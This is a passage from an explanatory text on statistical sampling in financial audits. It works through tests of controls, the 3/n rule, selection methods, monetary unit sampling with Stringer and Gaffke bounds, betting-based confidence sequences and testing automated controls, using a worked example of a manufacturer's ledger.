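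The *tolerable rate* is the highest deviation rate the auditor will accept without relying less on the control. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10% or more for one who plans to rely on it less or has other evidence. The AICPA's illustrative ranges run from 2–7% for substantial reliance to 11–20% for little reliance. An auditor who would tolerate an even higher rate has little reason to test the control.

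The rate of misstatement is normally lower than the deviation rate, because an unsigned voucher may still be for a genuine purchase. A 5% deviation rate in a safeguard on payments may therefore be less serious than it seems.

The auditor also sets an allowable risk, usually 5% or 10%, of accepting a control that fails more often than the tolerable rate. This risk is separate from the audit risk model's control risk, which remains a matter of judgement.

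### Why 60 clean vouchers are enough

The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and a sample of 60 items. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low if the sample contains no deviations, and too high if it contains two or more. The calculation is short, but the standard does not show it.

Suppose that exactly 5% of the manufacturer's vouchers are unsigned. A voucher chosen at random then has a 95% chance of being signed. The chance that all 60 are signed is

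0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

If more than 5% are unsigned, a clean sample is even less likely. An auditor who accepts the control only after 60 clean vouchers will therefore accept a control this bad less than 5% of the time. (A sample of 59 would just do.)

The unsigned voucher could be any of the 60, so the chance of exactly one deviation is 60 × 0.05 × 0.95^59, or about 14.5%. Adding the 4.6% chance of no deviations gives a 19% chance of one or fewer. There are 1,770 possible pairs of vouchers, so the chance of exactly two deviations is 1,770 × 0.05² × 0.95^58, or about 22.6%, which brings the chance of two or fewer to 42%. The last column of the table gives the AICPA's *upper limit*, the largest true rate compatible with the sample at 95% confidence.

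| Deviations in 60 items | Rate in the sample | Chance of this few or fewer if the true rate is 5% | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 19% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 42% | 10.2% |

With two deviations, the best estimate of the true rate is 3.3%, which is below the tolerable rate. The control still fails the test, because a control with a 5% failure rate would produce two or fewer deviations 42% of the time. The PCAOB's example does not include a sample with one deviation, but that sample would also fail at an allowable risk of 5% or 10%.

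### The 3/n rule

After a clean sample of any size, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For *n* items:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When a sample contains no failures, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The limit is about 3% for 100 items and about 1.5% for 200, both of which match the AICPA's tables. The shortcut is slightly too cautious for small samples. For 10 items it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. If the auditor finds one failure, the 3 becomes 4.75, and with two it becomes 6.3. For a sample with no failures at 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3.

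Ruling out rare failures takes a much larger sample than ruling out common ones, because each halving of the upper limit requires a sample twice as large. An auditor would need 3,000 clean vouchers to show that fewer than one payment in 1,000 was unsigned, and 3 million to show that fewer than one in a million was.

The 95% is also easy to misread. The calculation above gives the chance of a clean sample if the control is bad. It does not give the chance that the control is bad after a clean sample, which is a conditional risk like the one in the last section. Yet the FRC's review of the seven firms reports that auditors take 95% confidence in a test to mean a 95% probability that the balance they are testing is not materially misstated.

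### Why the size of the population hardly matters

The number of payments does not appear in the formula. This surprises many people, who expect ten million payments to require a much larger sample than ten thousand.

If 500 of the manufacturer's 10,000 vouchers are unsigned, the first voucher drawn has a 95% chance of being signed. If it is, 9,499 of the remaining 9,999 are signed, so the second has a 94.9995% chance. Removing a few dozen vouchers barely changes the proportion unsigned, and with ten million payments it changes even less. The next table gives the exact chance of a clean sample of 60 when 5% of vouchers are unsigned.

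| Payments in the year | Unsigned vouchers | Chance that all 60 sampled vouchers are signed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 4.6% |

Population size makes much difference to the sample needed only when the population is small, and in that case the formula gives a larger sample than necessary. For a test that allows one deviation, the AICPA's table gives a sample of 45 items for a population of 50, 87 for 500, and 93 for both 5,000 and 100,000.

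The sample puts an upper bound on the rate of failure, and the same rate means far more failures in a larger population. At a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor would accept up to 500 unsigned vouchers out of 10,000, or up to 500,000 out of ten million. The rate is also an average across the whole population. If one branch handles 2% of the payments and its manager never signs anything, the company's overall rate may be only 2%, and a sample of 60 will miss the branch 30% of the time. An auditor who wants a separate conclusion about each of ten branches needs ten samples of about 60. Likewise, if the company replaced the control halfway through the year, an auditor who wants to rely on each version separately needs a sample for each.

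### Random and haphazard selection

These calculations assume that the auditor chooses the vouchers at random, for example by having a computer draw voucher numbers. Every voucher then has a known chance of selection. The 4.6% holds however the unsigned vouchers are distributed, even if they all come from one clerk. Random selection lets the auditor calculate how often a sample will be misleading, though it does not guarantee a typical sample.

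Auditors have often used *haphazard* selection instead. The auditor pulls vouchers from a drawer or picks lines from a list with no fixed method, while trying to avoid conscious bias. The international standard, in the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), permits this for non-statistical samples. But nobody knows each item's chance of selection.

Suppose the manufacturer keeps 2,000 of its 10,000 vouchers in a basement archive. A quarter of those are unsigned, and all the other vouchers in both places are signed, so the overall rate is 5%. A random sample would draw about one voucher in five from the basement. If the auditor draws only one in ten from there because it is less convenient, the chance that any given pick is unsigned falls to 2.5%. A sample of 60 then has a 22% chance of containing no unsigned vouchers, instead of 4.6%.

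Some experts have recommended making haphazard samples up to twice as large to compensate. In this example that would work, because 120 vouchers would all be clean only 4.8% of the time. (The auditor would still be wrong to apply the 3/n rule and report an upper limit of 2.5%.) But if the auditor never went to the basement, no sample would be large enough, and an auditor who is unaware of a bias can't know how much to compensate for it.

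*The effectiveness of increasing sample size* (2001), by Hall, Herron and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 142 participants chose haphazard samples from two simulated populations, one of items in inventory bins and one of vouchers. The participants picked some kinds of item too often. Larger samples made no significant difference to this bias in one population and reduced it only slightly in the other. The researchers' summary in the Journal of Accountancy, *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001), adds that the participants were final-year accounting students and that the size and location of the items influenced their choices.

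Practising auditors might do better than students, but experience may not correct a habit they are unaware of. A later article, *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), summarises three experiments in which people chose from lists of accounting records. The haphazard samples again differed from random ones in several ways. The researchers had expected people to save effort, to be swayed by the look of the entries, and to aim for variety. Aiming for variety distorts a sample because random samples often contain clusters. None of these experiments shows that auditors reached wrong conclusions about real controls. That would happen only if the neglected items were also more likely to be deviations, which is plausible when both the filing and the approvals are careless.

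Two other methods fall between the extremes. In *systematic* selection, the auditor picks a random starting point and then takes, say, every 200th item. This usually works as well as random selection, unless the list has a pattern that matches the interval. The AICPA describes a construction payroll that lists each crew leader followed by nine workers, so a sample of every tenth name contains either all the leaders or none. In *block* selection, the auditor takes everything from a few periods, as in the old practice of checking one month's vouchers. The vouchers from three days may number in the hundreds, but they are a sample of only three working days out of about 250.

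Haphazard selection made sense when records were on paper and numbering them was tedious. Companies can now usually export a list of transactions, and a spreadsheet can draw a random sample from it in seconds. Even so, *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large firms and found that five allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls. Only one of those five required a larger sample for it. British inspectors later found audit files that gave the selection method as "Random" when the auditors had picked the items haphazardly. After the FRC's review, all seven firms it covered agreed to consider naming random selection as the preferred method. An auditor checking that goods on warehouse shelves appear in the stock records may still have to pick haphazardly, because there is no independent list of what is on the shelves.

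### Missing documents

The auditor now looks up each selected voucher. If the company properly cancelled the payment, the voucher is void and there was nothing to approve, so the auditor replaces it with another. If a voucher is missing, the auditor normally has to count it as a deviation.

The auditor counts a missing voucher as a deviation, even though the manager may well have signed it, because the signature was probably the only evidence of approval. The bank or the supplier can confirm only that the payment was genuine. Replacing missing vouchers with others would assume that they are no worse than the rest, but a department that skips approvals may also be careless with its files. Staff could also pass the test by throwing away unsigned vouchers before the auditor arrived. Under PCAOB and AICPA guidance, the auditor should also consider why the document is missing.

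The international standard is nearly as strict about excuses. A manager may say that a deviation was a one-off, perhaps because a temporary clerk was filling in that week. The auditor can treat it as an *anomaly* only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work shows with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest of the population.

### Accepting bad controls and rejecting good ones

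The 60-item test limits the risk of relying on a bad control, which is the more serious sampling error, but it often rejects good controls. The table compares it with a test that allows one deviation in 93 items and has almost the same risk of accepting a control that fails 5% of the time.

| True deviation rate | Chance of passing with none in 60 | Chance of passing with at most one in 93 |
|---|---|---|
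| 0.5% | 74% | 92% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A control that fails once in 100 cases is well within the tolerable rate, but it has a 45% chance of failing the 60-item test. Examining 33 more vouchers cuts that chance to 24%. The closer the true rate is to the tolerable rate, the larger the sample needed to tell them apart. By the AICPA's calculation, an auditor who expects 3% of items to be deviations and tolerates 5% needs a sample of 361 items. The AICPA's guide does not recommend testing that many because it would not be worth the money.

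Most firms plan for no deviations and accept the risk of rejecting good controls. The policies that Christensen and colleagues collected mostly combine 90% or 95% confidence with a tolerable rate between 5% and 10%, which implies samples of 22 to 59 items. The FRC found a wider range of 10 to 60 for controls that operate many times a day, although firms use the smallest samples only when the risk is low and they need little assurance from the control. A sample of ten items with no deviations shows with 95% confidence only that the deviation rate is below 26%. One of the seven firms did not base its sample sizes on a statistical model, and some of the others initially struggled to explain how theirs were derived.

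### Fixed and sequential plans

All the tests so far are *fixed* plans, in which the auditor chooses the sample size in advance. The auditor may stop early only once the control is certain to fail, even if every remaining item is clean. In a *sequential* plan, the auditor examines a first group of items and then decides whether to accept the control, reject it or examine more. The AICPA gives a four-step sequential plan for a tolerable rate of 5% and an allowable risk of 10%.

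| Step | Items examined so far | Accept the control if total deviations are | Reduce reliance if total deviations reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 101 | 1 or fewer | 4 |
| 3 | 152 | 2 or fewer | 4 |
| 4 | 203 | 3 or fewer | 4 |

A bad control has four chances to pass under the plan, so each step has to be strict enough to keep the total risk of passing it within the allowable 10%. A control that fails 5% of the time has a 7.7% chance of passing at the first step and about a 2.1% chance of passing at one of the later steps, for a total of 9.8%.

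Sequential plans save work when controls are good. If the true deviation rate is 0.5%, the auditor examines 65 items on average, against 77 in the equivalent fixed plan. But an unlucky auditor may have to examine all 203, which can take longer than not relying on the control and testing more transactions directly. Some auditors therefore abandon the plan after the second group if they have found two or three deviations.

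Auditors sometimes extend a fixed sample after seeing the result, which makes them more likely to accept a failing control. At two of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues, an auditor who finds deviations can double the sample and accept the control if no more appear. Suppose the original sample is 60 and the control fails 5% of the time. The risk of accepting the control rises only slightly, from 4.6% to 5.3%, if the auditor extends the sample after a single deviation, but it rises to 9% if the auditor does so after any number of deviations. Another firm said it typically does not extend its samples, because testing more items would probably turn up more deviations.

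### After the count

The auditor also has to find out why each deviation happened. One forged signature counts as a single deviation, but it is a stronger warning than three vouchers that a busy manager forgot to sign, because it raises doubts about the people involved and about other parts of the audit. If the deviations have something in common, such as the same branch or month, the auditor may examine every item that shares that feature.

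When a control fails the test, the auditor can look for another control that would have caught the same errors and test that one. Otherwise the auditor has to rely less on the company's controls and, under the audit risk model, test more of the payments themselves. In that test the auditor needs to find out how much money is wrong, which a count of missing signatures cannot show.

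## Sampling to bound an amount of money

According to the manufacturer's books, its 5,000 customers owe it $12.5 million. The auditor wants to know whether that total could be too high by more than the tolerable misstatement of $375,000. Counting wrong balances, as the auditor counted unsigned vouchers, would not answer this, because the errors in ten wrong balances could total a few dollars or a few hundred thousand.

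*Monetary unit sampling* avoids the problem by treating each dollar of debt as a separate item. Every recorded dollar has the same chance of selection, so the auditor is ten times as likely to pick a customer who owes $20,000 as one who owes $2,000. The auditor can then use the calculations from the last section to bound the share of the $12.5 million that is false. The tolerable amount is 3% of the total, and under the 3/n rule, a sample of 100 dollars with no false ones is enough to rule out a rate of 3%.

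### Choosing the dollars

To find the sampling interval, the auditor divides the tolerable misstatement by a factor that depends on the allowable risk. For a 5% risk the factor is 3.0, the same 3 as in the 3/n rule, and the interval is $125,000. Taking one dollar from every $125,000 of debt gives a sample of 100.

The 5% here is TD in the audit risk model, and it suits an auditor who relies on the sample alone. In the earlier plan, the auditor also relied heavily on the controls and the analytical procedures, so the sample was allowed to miss a third of bad accounts. At that level of risk, the factor would be 1.1 and the sample size only 37.

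Next the auditor goes down the list of customers, keeping a running total. A computer picks a random starting point between 1 and 125,000, say 48,217, and the auditor takes that dollar and every 125,000th dollar after it.

| Customer | Recorded debt | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $30,000 | – |
| B | $52,000 | $82,000 | 48,217th |
| C | $4,000 | $86,000 | – |
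| D | $110,000 | $196,000 | 173,217th |
| E | $96,000 | $292,000 | – |
| F | $10,000 | $302,000 | 298,217th |

An auditor cannot check a single dollar of a debt, so they check the whole balance that contains it, usually by asking the customer to confirm the amount. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), New Zealand's edition of the international sampling standard, does not count every difference as a misstatement in this test. For example, it excludes a payment that the customer sent before the confirmation date and the company received shortly afterwards, and a payment credited to the wrong customer, which leaves the total unchanged. If a customer does not reply, the auditor can look for later payments and check which invoices they settled. If that fails, the auditor has to treat the balance as misstated. The PCAOB lets the auditor leave such items unexamined if counting them all as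 misstated would not change the conclusion.

A customer with the average balance of $2,500 has a 2% chance of selection, the same chance every customer would have in a simple random sample of 100. Customer D's chance is 88%. Anyone who owed $125,000 or more would be certain to be selected, because the auditor's steps are no larger than that balance.

The number of customers still makes no difference to the sample size, but the amount of money does. If the debts came to $25 million and the tolerable amount stayed at $375,000, the auditor would need 200 items.

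### From one error to an upper limit

Suppose 99 of the 100 selected balances are right, but customer F owes $8,000 instead of the recorded $10,000. Auditors call the overstated fraction of a balance its *taint*, which here is 20%. Each selected dollar stands for $125,000 of the ledger, so the auditor *projects* the error to the whole ledger as 20% of $125,000, or $25,000.

The same $2,000 error in customer D's balance would be a taint of 1.8% and would project to only about $2,300. The projection is smaller because the auditor is more likely to select a larger balance. The auditor selects about one in every 12.5 balances of $10,000, so an error found in one of them suggests about a dozen more in those not selected. But they select nearly all balances of $110,000, so few errors in those can fall outside the sample. A sampling expert at one of the six large firms surveyed by Christensen and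 colleagues said that most auditors can't recalculate a projection by hand and don't understand which errors cause large projections.

The projected $25,000 is the auditor's best estimate of the total misstatement, but the true total could be higher, so the auditor also calculates an upper limit. In the last section, finding one failure raised the factor from 3.00 to 4.75, an increase of 1.75. Customer F's dollar is 20% false, so the auditor adds 20% of that increase to 3.00.

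| Part of the upper limit | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a clean sample | 3.00 × $125,000 | $375,000 |
| Projected misstatement | 0.20 × $125,000 | $25,000 |
| Further allowance for sampling risk | 0.75 × $25,000 | $18,750 |
| Upper limit | | $418,750 |

The upper limit is about $419,000, above the tolerable $375,000. The test therefore fails, even though the best estimate is only a fifteenth of the tolerable amount.

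The reason is that the auditor planned for no errors. Even a clean sample would have brought the limit down only to exactly $375,000, leaving no room for error. Suppose that 1% of the ledger's dollars sit in balances that are 20% too high, making the true misstatement $25,000. This is a healthy ledger, but a sample of 100 will hit at least one of those balances, and fail, about 63% of the time. If the auditor had allowed for one 20% error, the interval would have been about $112,000 and the sample 112 items. Those twelve extra confirmations would have roughly halved the chance of failure, to 31%.

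### After the test fails

A failed test means only that the auditor cannot use this sample to rule out, at the chosen risk, that the debts are overstated by $375,000. The auditor may ask management to investigate and correct the error and any others like it, or do more audit work. Correcting customer F's balance alone would lower the upper limit by just $2,000.

The auditor's next step depends on why the error happened. If a clerk had billed one product at last year's prices, the auditor could list every invoice for that product and have management recalculate them. The company would then know which customers had been overcharged and by how much. A projection doesn't provide this detail, and XRB warns that it may not be enough to determine the amount the company should record.

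The error may also undermine other parts of the audit. For example, the PCAOB says that an auditor who finds many errors when confirming customers' debts may have to reassess the controls over sales and cash receipts, which other tests had relied on. At the end of the audit, the auditor adds the projected misstatements from every sample to the errors found in other ways and considers whether the accounts as a whole could be materially wrong.

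Enlarging the sample only after a bad result raises the risk of a wrong acceptance, as it does with tests of controls. Here, twelve more clean items would lower the upper limit to about $374,000, and the test would pass. But if 3% of the ledger's dollars were completely fictitious, a fixed sample of 100 would miss them all 4.8% of the time. If an auditor who found one fictitious debt extended the sample to 159 items, the size at which the ledger would pass under the formula with one such error, the risk of accepting the ledger would rise to 7.2%.

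### Errors dismissed as one-offs

Management may find it easier to argue that customer F's error was an anomaly. If the auditor agrees, they don't need to project the error, so they count the actual $2,000 instead of the projected $25,000. Once the company corrects the $2,000, the upper limit returns to $375,000 and the test passes.

The international standard applies the same strict test here as to deviations from controls, so an explanation from management is not enough. Under XRB's matching text, any anomaly that the company leaves uncorrected still counts towards the total at its actual amount.

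The strictness makes statistical sense because nearly every error has its own cause, such as a temporary clerk or a misread digit, and the other errors in the ledger will have different causes. Checking everything else the temporary clerk entered may show that the clerk made no other errors, but it gives no information about misread digits. The auditor projects customer F's error because it came up in a random sample, which would have been just as likely to turn up an error with some other cause.

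Firms have applied the rule unevenly. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, one firm banned auditors from treating errors as anomalies. Auditors at another firm did so less than half of the time when they used sampling in tests of details, and did not need to consult anyone outside the audit team. "Less than half" could still be far more often than the "extremely rare circumstances" the standard describes.

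### The Stringer bound

The upper limit in the table is a *Stringer bound*, after the American accountant Kenneth Stringer, who published it in 1963. When there are several errors, the auditor ranks the taints from largest to smallest and multiplies each by the next increase in the factor:

upper limit = interval × (3.00 + 1.75 × largest taint + 1.55 × second-largest taint + …)

With taints of 50% and 20%, the manufacturer's limit would be $125,000 × (3.00 + 0.875 + 0.31), or about $523,000.

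Auditors need a special formula because the usual margin of error, the kind reported with opinion polls, fails on ledgers. It is based on the variation within the sample, which is very small when 99 balances are correct and one has a small error. For the manufacturer it would give an upper limit of about $66,000, and for a sample of 100 correct balances it would give zero, even though the other 4,900 could contain errors. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true average when each item can take one of three values. With 30 items, nominal 95% intervals from the standard methods did so as little as 31% of the time.

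Stringer's formula errs in the other direction. The first term, $375,000, allows for errors that the sample missed and treats each one as a completely fictitious debt, though real errors are often partial. If the auditor knew that no customer's balance was more than 20% too high, the limit would be 20% of 4.75 × $125,000, or about $119,000, and the manufacturer would pass comfortably. But the auditor can't know this, and a search for fraud has to allow for fictitious customers.

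According to *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021), Stringer's widely used formula performs well in practice but has no proof that its limits hold as often as they should. Pap and van Zuijlen showed in 1995 that it can fail at confidence levels below 50%, and its validity at higher levels was unknown. This matters for audits because three of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allow confidence levels of 30% to 40%, within the range where the formula can fail, when other evidence is strong.

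The mathematician Norbert Gaffke proposed an alternative to Stringer's bound in 2005. The auditor adds to the sample one imaginary item that is 100% false, then repeatedly averages all the taints with random weights. The upper limit is the value that 95% of those averages fall below. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proves Gaffke's conjecture that the underlying test is valid for samples of every size. The proof does not cover Stringer's bound, which still lacks one.

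For the manufacturer's sample, Gaffke's method gives a limit of about $396,000, which is about $23,000 lower than Stringer's, but the test would still fail. About $7,000 of the difference comes from the rounded factors that auditors use. The proof requires independent draws, so the auditor would have to pick 100 dollars at random instead of taking every 125,000th. Abraham has published free software that computes Gaffke's interval in less than a millisecond, but audit firms would still have to rewrite their manuals and persuade inspectors to accept a new method.

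### Understatements and missing debts

Monetary unit sampling finds overstatements well because the extra dollars in an overstated balance make it more likely to be selected, but an understatement makes selection less likely. If a customer owes $100,000 and the ledger shows $100, the balance has a 0.08% chance of selection. If the ledger omits the debt entirely, it cannot be selected. Accounts in credit, perhaps because the customer has overpaid, contain no positive dollars and also need a separate test.

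The upper limit does not cover large understatements either, because Stringer's formula assumes that a balance can be wrong by at most 100% of its recorded value. That is true of overstatements, but the $100 balance is understated by 99,900%, and no sample of recorded dollars can bound errors of that kind.

This matters more for the company's own debts than for its customers' debts. A manager who wants the business to look healthy will inflate what customers owe and leave out what the company owes to suppliers. The PCAOB suggests looking for omitted purchases by sampling payments made after the year end, since a supplier whose bill was never recorded will still want to be paid. The auditor can then check whether each payment was for goods received before the year end.

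### Sampling customers instead of dollars

Some auditors sample whole customers, giving each the same chance of being selected. This is inefficient because a few customers usually owe most of the money. Suppose 1,000 of the manufacturer's customers owe 90% of the $12.5 million and the other 4,000 owe the remaining $1.25 million. A random sample of 100 customers would include about 80 from the group that owes only 10% of the money.

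The remedy is *stratification*, in which the auditor divides the population into groups of similar items, called strata, and samples each one separately. Here the auditor might take 90 customers from the larger group and ten from the smaller. Items vary less within a group, so the auditor needs fewer of them to reach the same sampling risk. Monetary unit sampling produces this split automatically, since 90 of its 100 selected dollars will fall in the larger group. Auditors can also stratify by risk instead of size. An auditor testing the allowance for bad debts might group the balances by how long they have been overdue.

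The auditor projects the errors found in each stratum only to that stratum, then adds up the projections. An auditor who tested only the 1,000 larger customers would have no evidence about the other $1.25 million, which is more than three times the tolerable misstatement.

Auditors commonly use one of two methods to project an error from a sample of customers to all customers. Suppose 100 sampled customers have recorded debts of $400,000, which the auditor finds to be $2,000 too high. *Ratio projection* applies the 0.5% error rate to the whole $12.5 million and gives $62,500. *Difference projection* applies the average error of $20 to all 5,000 customers and gives $100,000. The results differ because the sampled customers happened to owe more than average. One firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues calculates both and uses the larger. Another prefers the ratio method but allows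 the difference method for errors about whether a transaction took place, which are less related to the transaction's size.

### Limits that hold while the sample grows

Election officials have also worked on when to stop checking. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes four pilot audits of elections held in three counties in 2008. Officials hand-counted randomly chosen batches of ballots and compared the results with the machine counts. They stopped once the evidence for the declared winner was strong enough, and otherwise checked more batches, up to a full hand count if necessary. This kind of audit, called a *risk-limiting audit*, guarantees a large, predetermined chance of a full hand count whenever the declared result is wrong. Its designers took the idea of selecting batches in proportion to how much error each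 could hold from accountants.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea back to accounting. PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest audit firms, helped to fund the work. The auditor checks one transaction at a time and recalculates the limits after each. These limits form a *confidence sequence*, which means the chance that even one of them is wrong is at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. The auditor can therefore stop whenever the limits are narrow enough.

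The method works by imaginary betting. For each possible value *m* of the misstated share of the ledger, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against *m* being the truth. After each transaction the gambler's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (observed error − expected error))

The observed error is the transaction's misstated fraction, adjusted for its chance of selection. The expected error is the error that *m* implies for the money not yet checked. If *m* is the true share, the bets are fair, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor rules out every value of *m* against which the gambler has reached $20, and the remaining values form the 95% interval.

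If the auditor draws the manufacturer's dollars independently and the gambler bets as much as possible against a misstated share of 3%, each clean dollar multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/0.97. The wealth passes $20 after 99 clean dollars, about the same number as in the fixed sample. A dollar with a 20% taint multiplies the wealth by 0.8/0.97, a loss of about a sixth, so with one such dollar the gambler passes $20 at the 106th draw. An auditor who had used this rule from the start could have found customer F's error, examined six more clean balances after the first hundred, and accepted the ledger without exceeding the 5% risk.

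A gambler who stakes everything goes broke on the first completely fictitious debt, and no amount of clean evidence after that helps. Staking half as much avoids ruin but requires 196 clean dollars instead of 99. Shekhar and colleagues adjust the stakes to the errors found so far, a reasonable compromise when nobody knows in advance what the errors look like.

### Using predictions to choose what to check

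An auditor may also have software that reads receipts and predicts which transactions are wrong. Shekhar and colleagues assume that nobody knows how accurate the software will be on a new company's records. They want the auditor to save work when the predictions are good and still get valid limits when they are bad.

If the software predicted errors perfectly, the best plan would be to select each transaction with a probability proportional to its recorded value multiplied by its predicted error, because every draw would estimate the total exactly. With imperfect predictions this plan is dangerous, because a fictitious sale that the software scored as safe might have almost no chance of selection. The researchers therefore recommend it only when the auditor knows how far the predictions can be from the truth.

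Without such a guarantee, the auditor selects transactions in proportion to recorded value and uses the scores afterwards to adjust the estimate. After each draw, the auditor compares the selected transaction's score with the average score expected from that draw. These differences average zero, so poor scores cannot bias the result. The auditor also uses the transactions already checked to estimate how closely scores and errors are correlated, and gives useless scores hardly any weight.

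The experiments used simulated ledgers in which large transactions were on average 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones. In some ledgers, 40–50% of the value of the large transactions was misstated and less than 1% of the value of the small ones. In others, the pattern was reversed. The aim was an interval no more than five percentage points wide, at 95% confidence. Over 500 runs, selecting transactions in proportion to their value took far fewer checks than giving each one the same chance of selection, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Equal-chance selection required checking the whole ledger unless the researchers also used the fact that the total error cannot exceed the errors already found plus all the unchecked money.

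Using predictions within 10% of the truth to choose which transactions to check reduced the number of checks further. In ledgers of 200 transactions, scores made up of nine parts truth and one part random noise also saved a good deal of work when used only for the adjustment. The saving shrank as the noise increased.

These results show that the method works as designed on data that suit it. They are weaker evidence of its value in a real audit, where most transactions have no error. An interval of five percentage points would be $625,000 wide on the manufacturer's ledger, which is too wide to test for a misstatement of $375,000. Like Stringer's bound, the method assumes that no transaction is wrong by more than its recorded value.

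Betting tests let an auditor stop sampling at any time, but later work shows that this freedom can weaken the evidence. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a fixed number of independent draws, Gaffke's test always gives evidence at least as strong as a standard betting test. Abraham found Gaffke's intervals 17–20% shorter than betting intervals for samples of up to 30. An auditor should therefore prefer Gaffke's method when sure of the sample size, and betting when they may need to extend the sample.

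Researchers are also applying these tools to data labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) divides the items into strata and audits their labels using confidence sequences, which it updates after every check. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), on AI systems that read administrative texts, shows why the calculation has to account for money. In its example, one item out of 1,000 carries a tenth of the total weight and has an 85% chance of being wrong, while all the others are right. The remaining 15% of the time, the sample shows no errors, and a formula for equally weighted items accepts a system whose true error rate is above the permitted 8%.

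### What the large firms do

Christensen and colleagues surveyed six firms and found that monetary unit sampling was the dominant method. Four of the firms emphasised statistical sampling for tests of details. All six required or encouraged auditors to examine every item larger than the tolerable misstatement, but their other policies could lead to very different samples. The table applies each firm's range of confidence levels to the manufacturer's debts, with no allowance for expected errors.

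| Firm | Confidence level | Sample for the manufacturer | Misstatement the auditor plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–95% | 12–100 | Based on the client's expected error rate |
| 2 | 63–95% | 34–100 | 20% of tolerable misstatement ($75,000) |
| 3 | 50–96% | 24–108 | The threshold for recording errors |
| 4 | 40–95% | 18–100 | Often zero |
| 5 | 33–95% | 14–100 | 0.25–0.75% of the balance ($31,250–$93,750) |
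| 6 | 50–95% | 24–100 | Often zero |

The firms nearly agree at the top of the range, where the auditor has little other evidence. Firm 1 uses 30% confidence only when inherent and control risks are low and the analytical procedures are effective. The audit risk model then gives a sample size of 12. Firms that plan for some misstatement would need larger samples than the table shows. In practice, most samples had between 10 and 100 items.

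Each firm used the same approach to tests of details for its listed and private clients. This surprised the researchers, because listed companies carry more risk of lawsuits and regulatory action. However, pressure from PCAOB inspectors had changed how some firms audited revenue. One firm required its auditors to test at least 25 items in PCAOB audits, where they might once have relied on analytical procedures alone.

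All six firms allowed haphazard selection in at least some tests of details, and three of them did not require a larger sample to compensate. For firms that do require one, the AICPA's guide suggests adding 10–50% to the sample size. A sample is non-statistical if the auditor selects it haphazardly or evaluates the result by judgement, even if the auditor used a statistical formula to choose its size. For this reason, XRB's standard says that sample size does not distinguish statistical from non-statistical sampling.

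The PCAOB's rule that a non-statistical sample should be at least as large as an efficient statistical one makes sense, because leaving out the calculation does not reduce the uncertainty. An auditor should not be able to test fewer items by switching methods. The board does let auditors weigh the cost of statistical sampling, which requires more training and more careful design and selection.

The rule equalises the amount of testing but not the conclusions. In the PCAOB's example, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000 and a projected misstatement of $10,000, and the auditor may be reasonably assured that the sampling risk is acceptably low. If that $10,000 came from a single error in a sample of 60, Stringer's upper limit at a 5% risk would be $67,500, and the account would fail. The sample would need about 93 items for the account to pass. The example is defensible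 because the board specifies that the sample must be appropriate, but the board gives no sample size.

An auditor who followed the example loosely would compare the manufacturer's projected error of $25,000 with the tolerable error of $375,000 and accept the ledger, even though it failed the statistical test. One firm's expert told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams sometimes fail to project an error at all because the amount in the sample looks small.

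## Why an automated control may be tested once

Suppose the manufacturer replaces managers' signatures on vouchers with a program that blocks any invoice it cannot match to a purchase order. The auditor needed 60 vouchers to test the managers, but auditors commonly test a program like this with one invoice of each kind it handles. They call this a *test of one*.

A sample of one item shows almost nothing about how often a control fails. The formula behind the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate after one correct result, because a control that failed 95% of the time would still pass one test in 20. The auditor relies instead on a three-premise argument about software.

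- **Repeatability:** the program always gives the same output for the same input.
- **Uniformity:** the program treats all invoices of one kind alike, and the auditor knows what the kinds are.
- **Stability:** nobody changes the program, or the data it uses, during the period in which the auditor relies on it.

If all three are true, one correct result represents every invoice of that kind. The same is not true of a manager who signs vouchers. An older version of the international standard on risk assessment, reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland, warns that people can bypass, ignore or override a manual control, so an auditor cannot assume that they apply it consistently.

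### Five invoices instead of 60

The manufacturer's program pays an invoice only if it quotes an open order, comes from the supplier named on that order, and is no more than 2% above the amount still unbilled. It blocks all other invoices. The auditor sets up a $10,000 order in a copy of the system and submits five invoices.

| Test invoice | Correct result |
|---|---|
| No order number | Block |
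| Right order number, wrong supplier | Block |
| Right order and supplier, $10,500 | Block |
| Right order and supplier, $10,000 | Pay |
| The same order billed a second time | Block |

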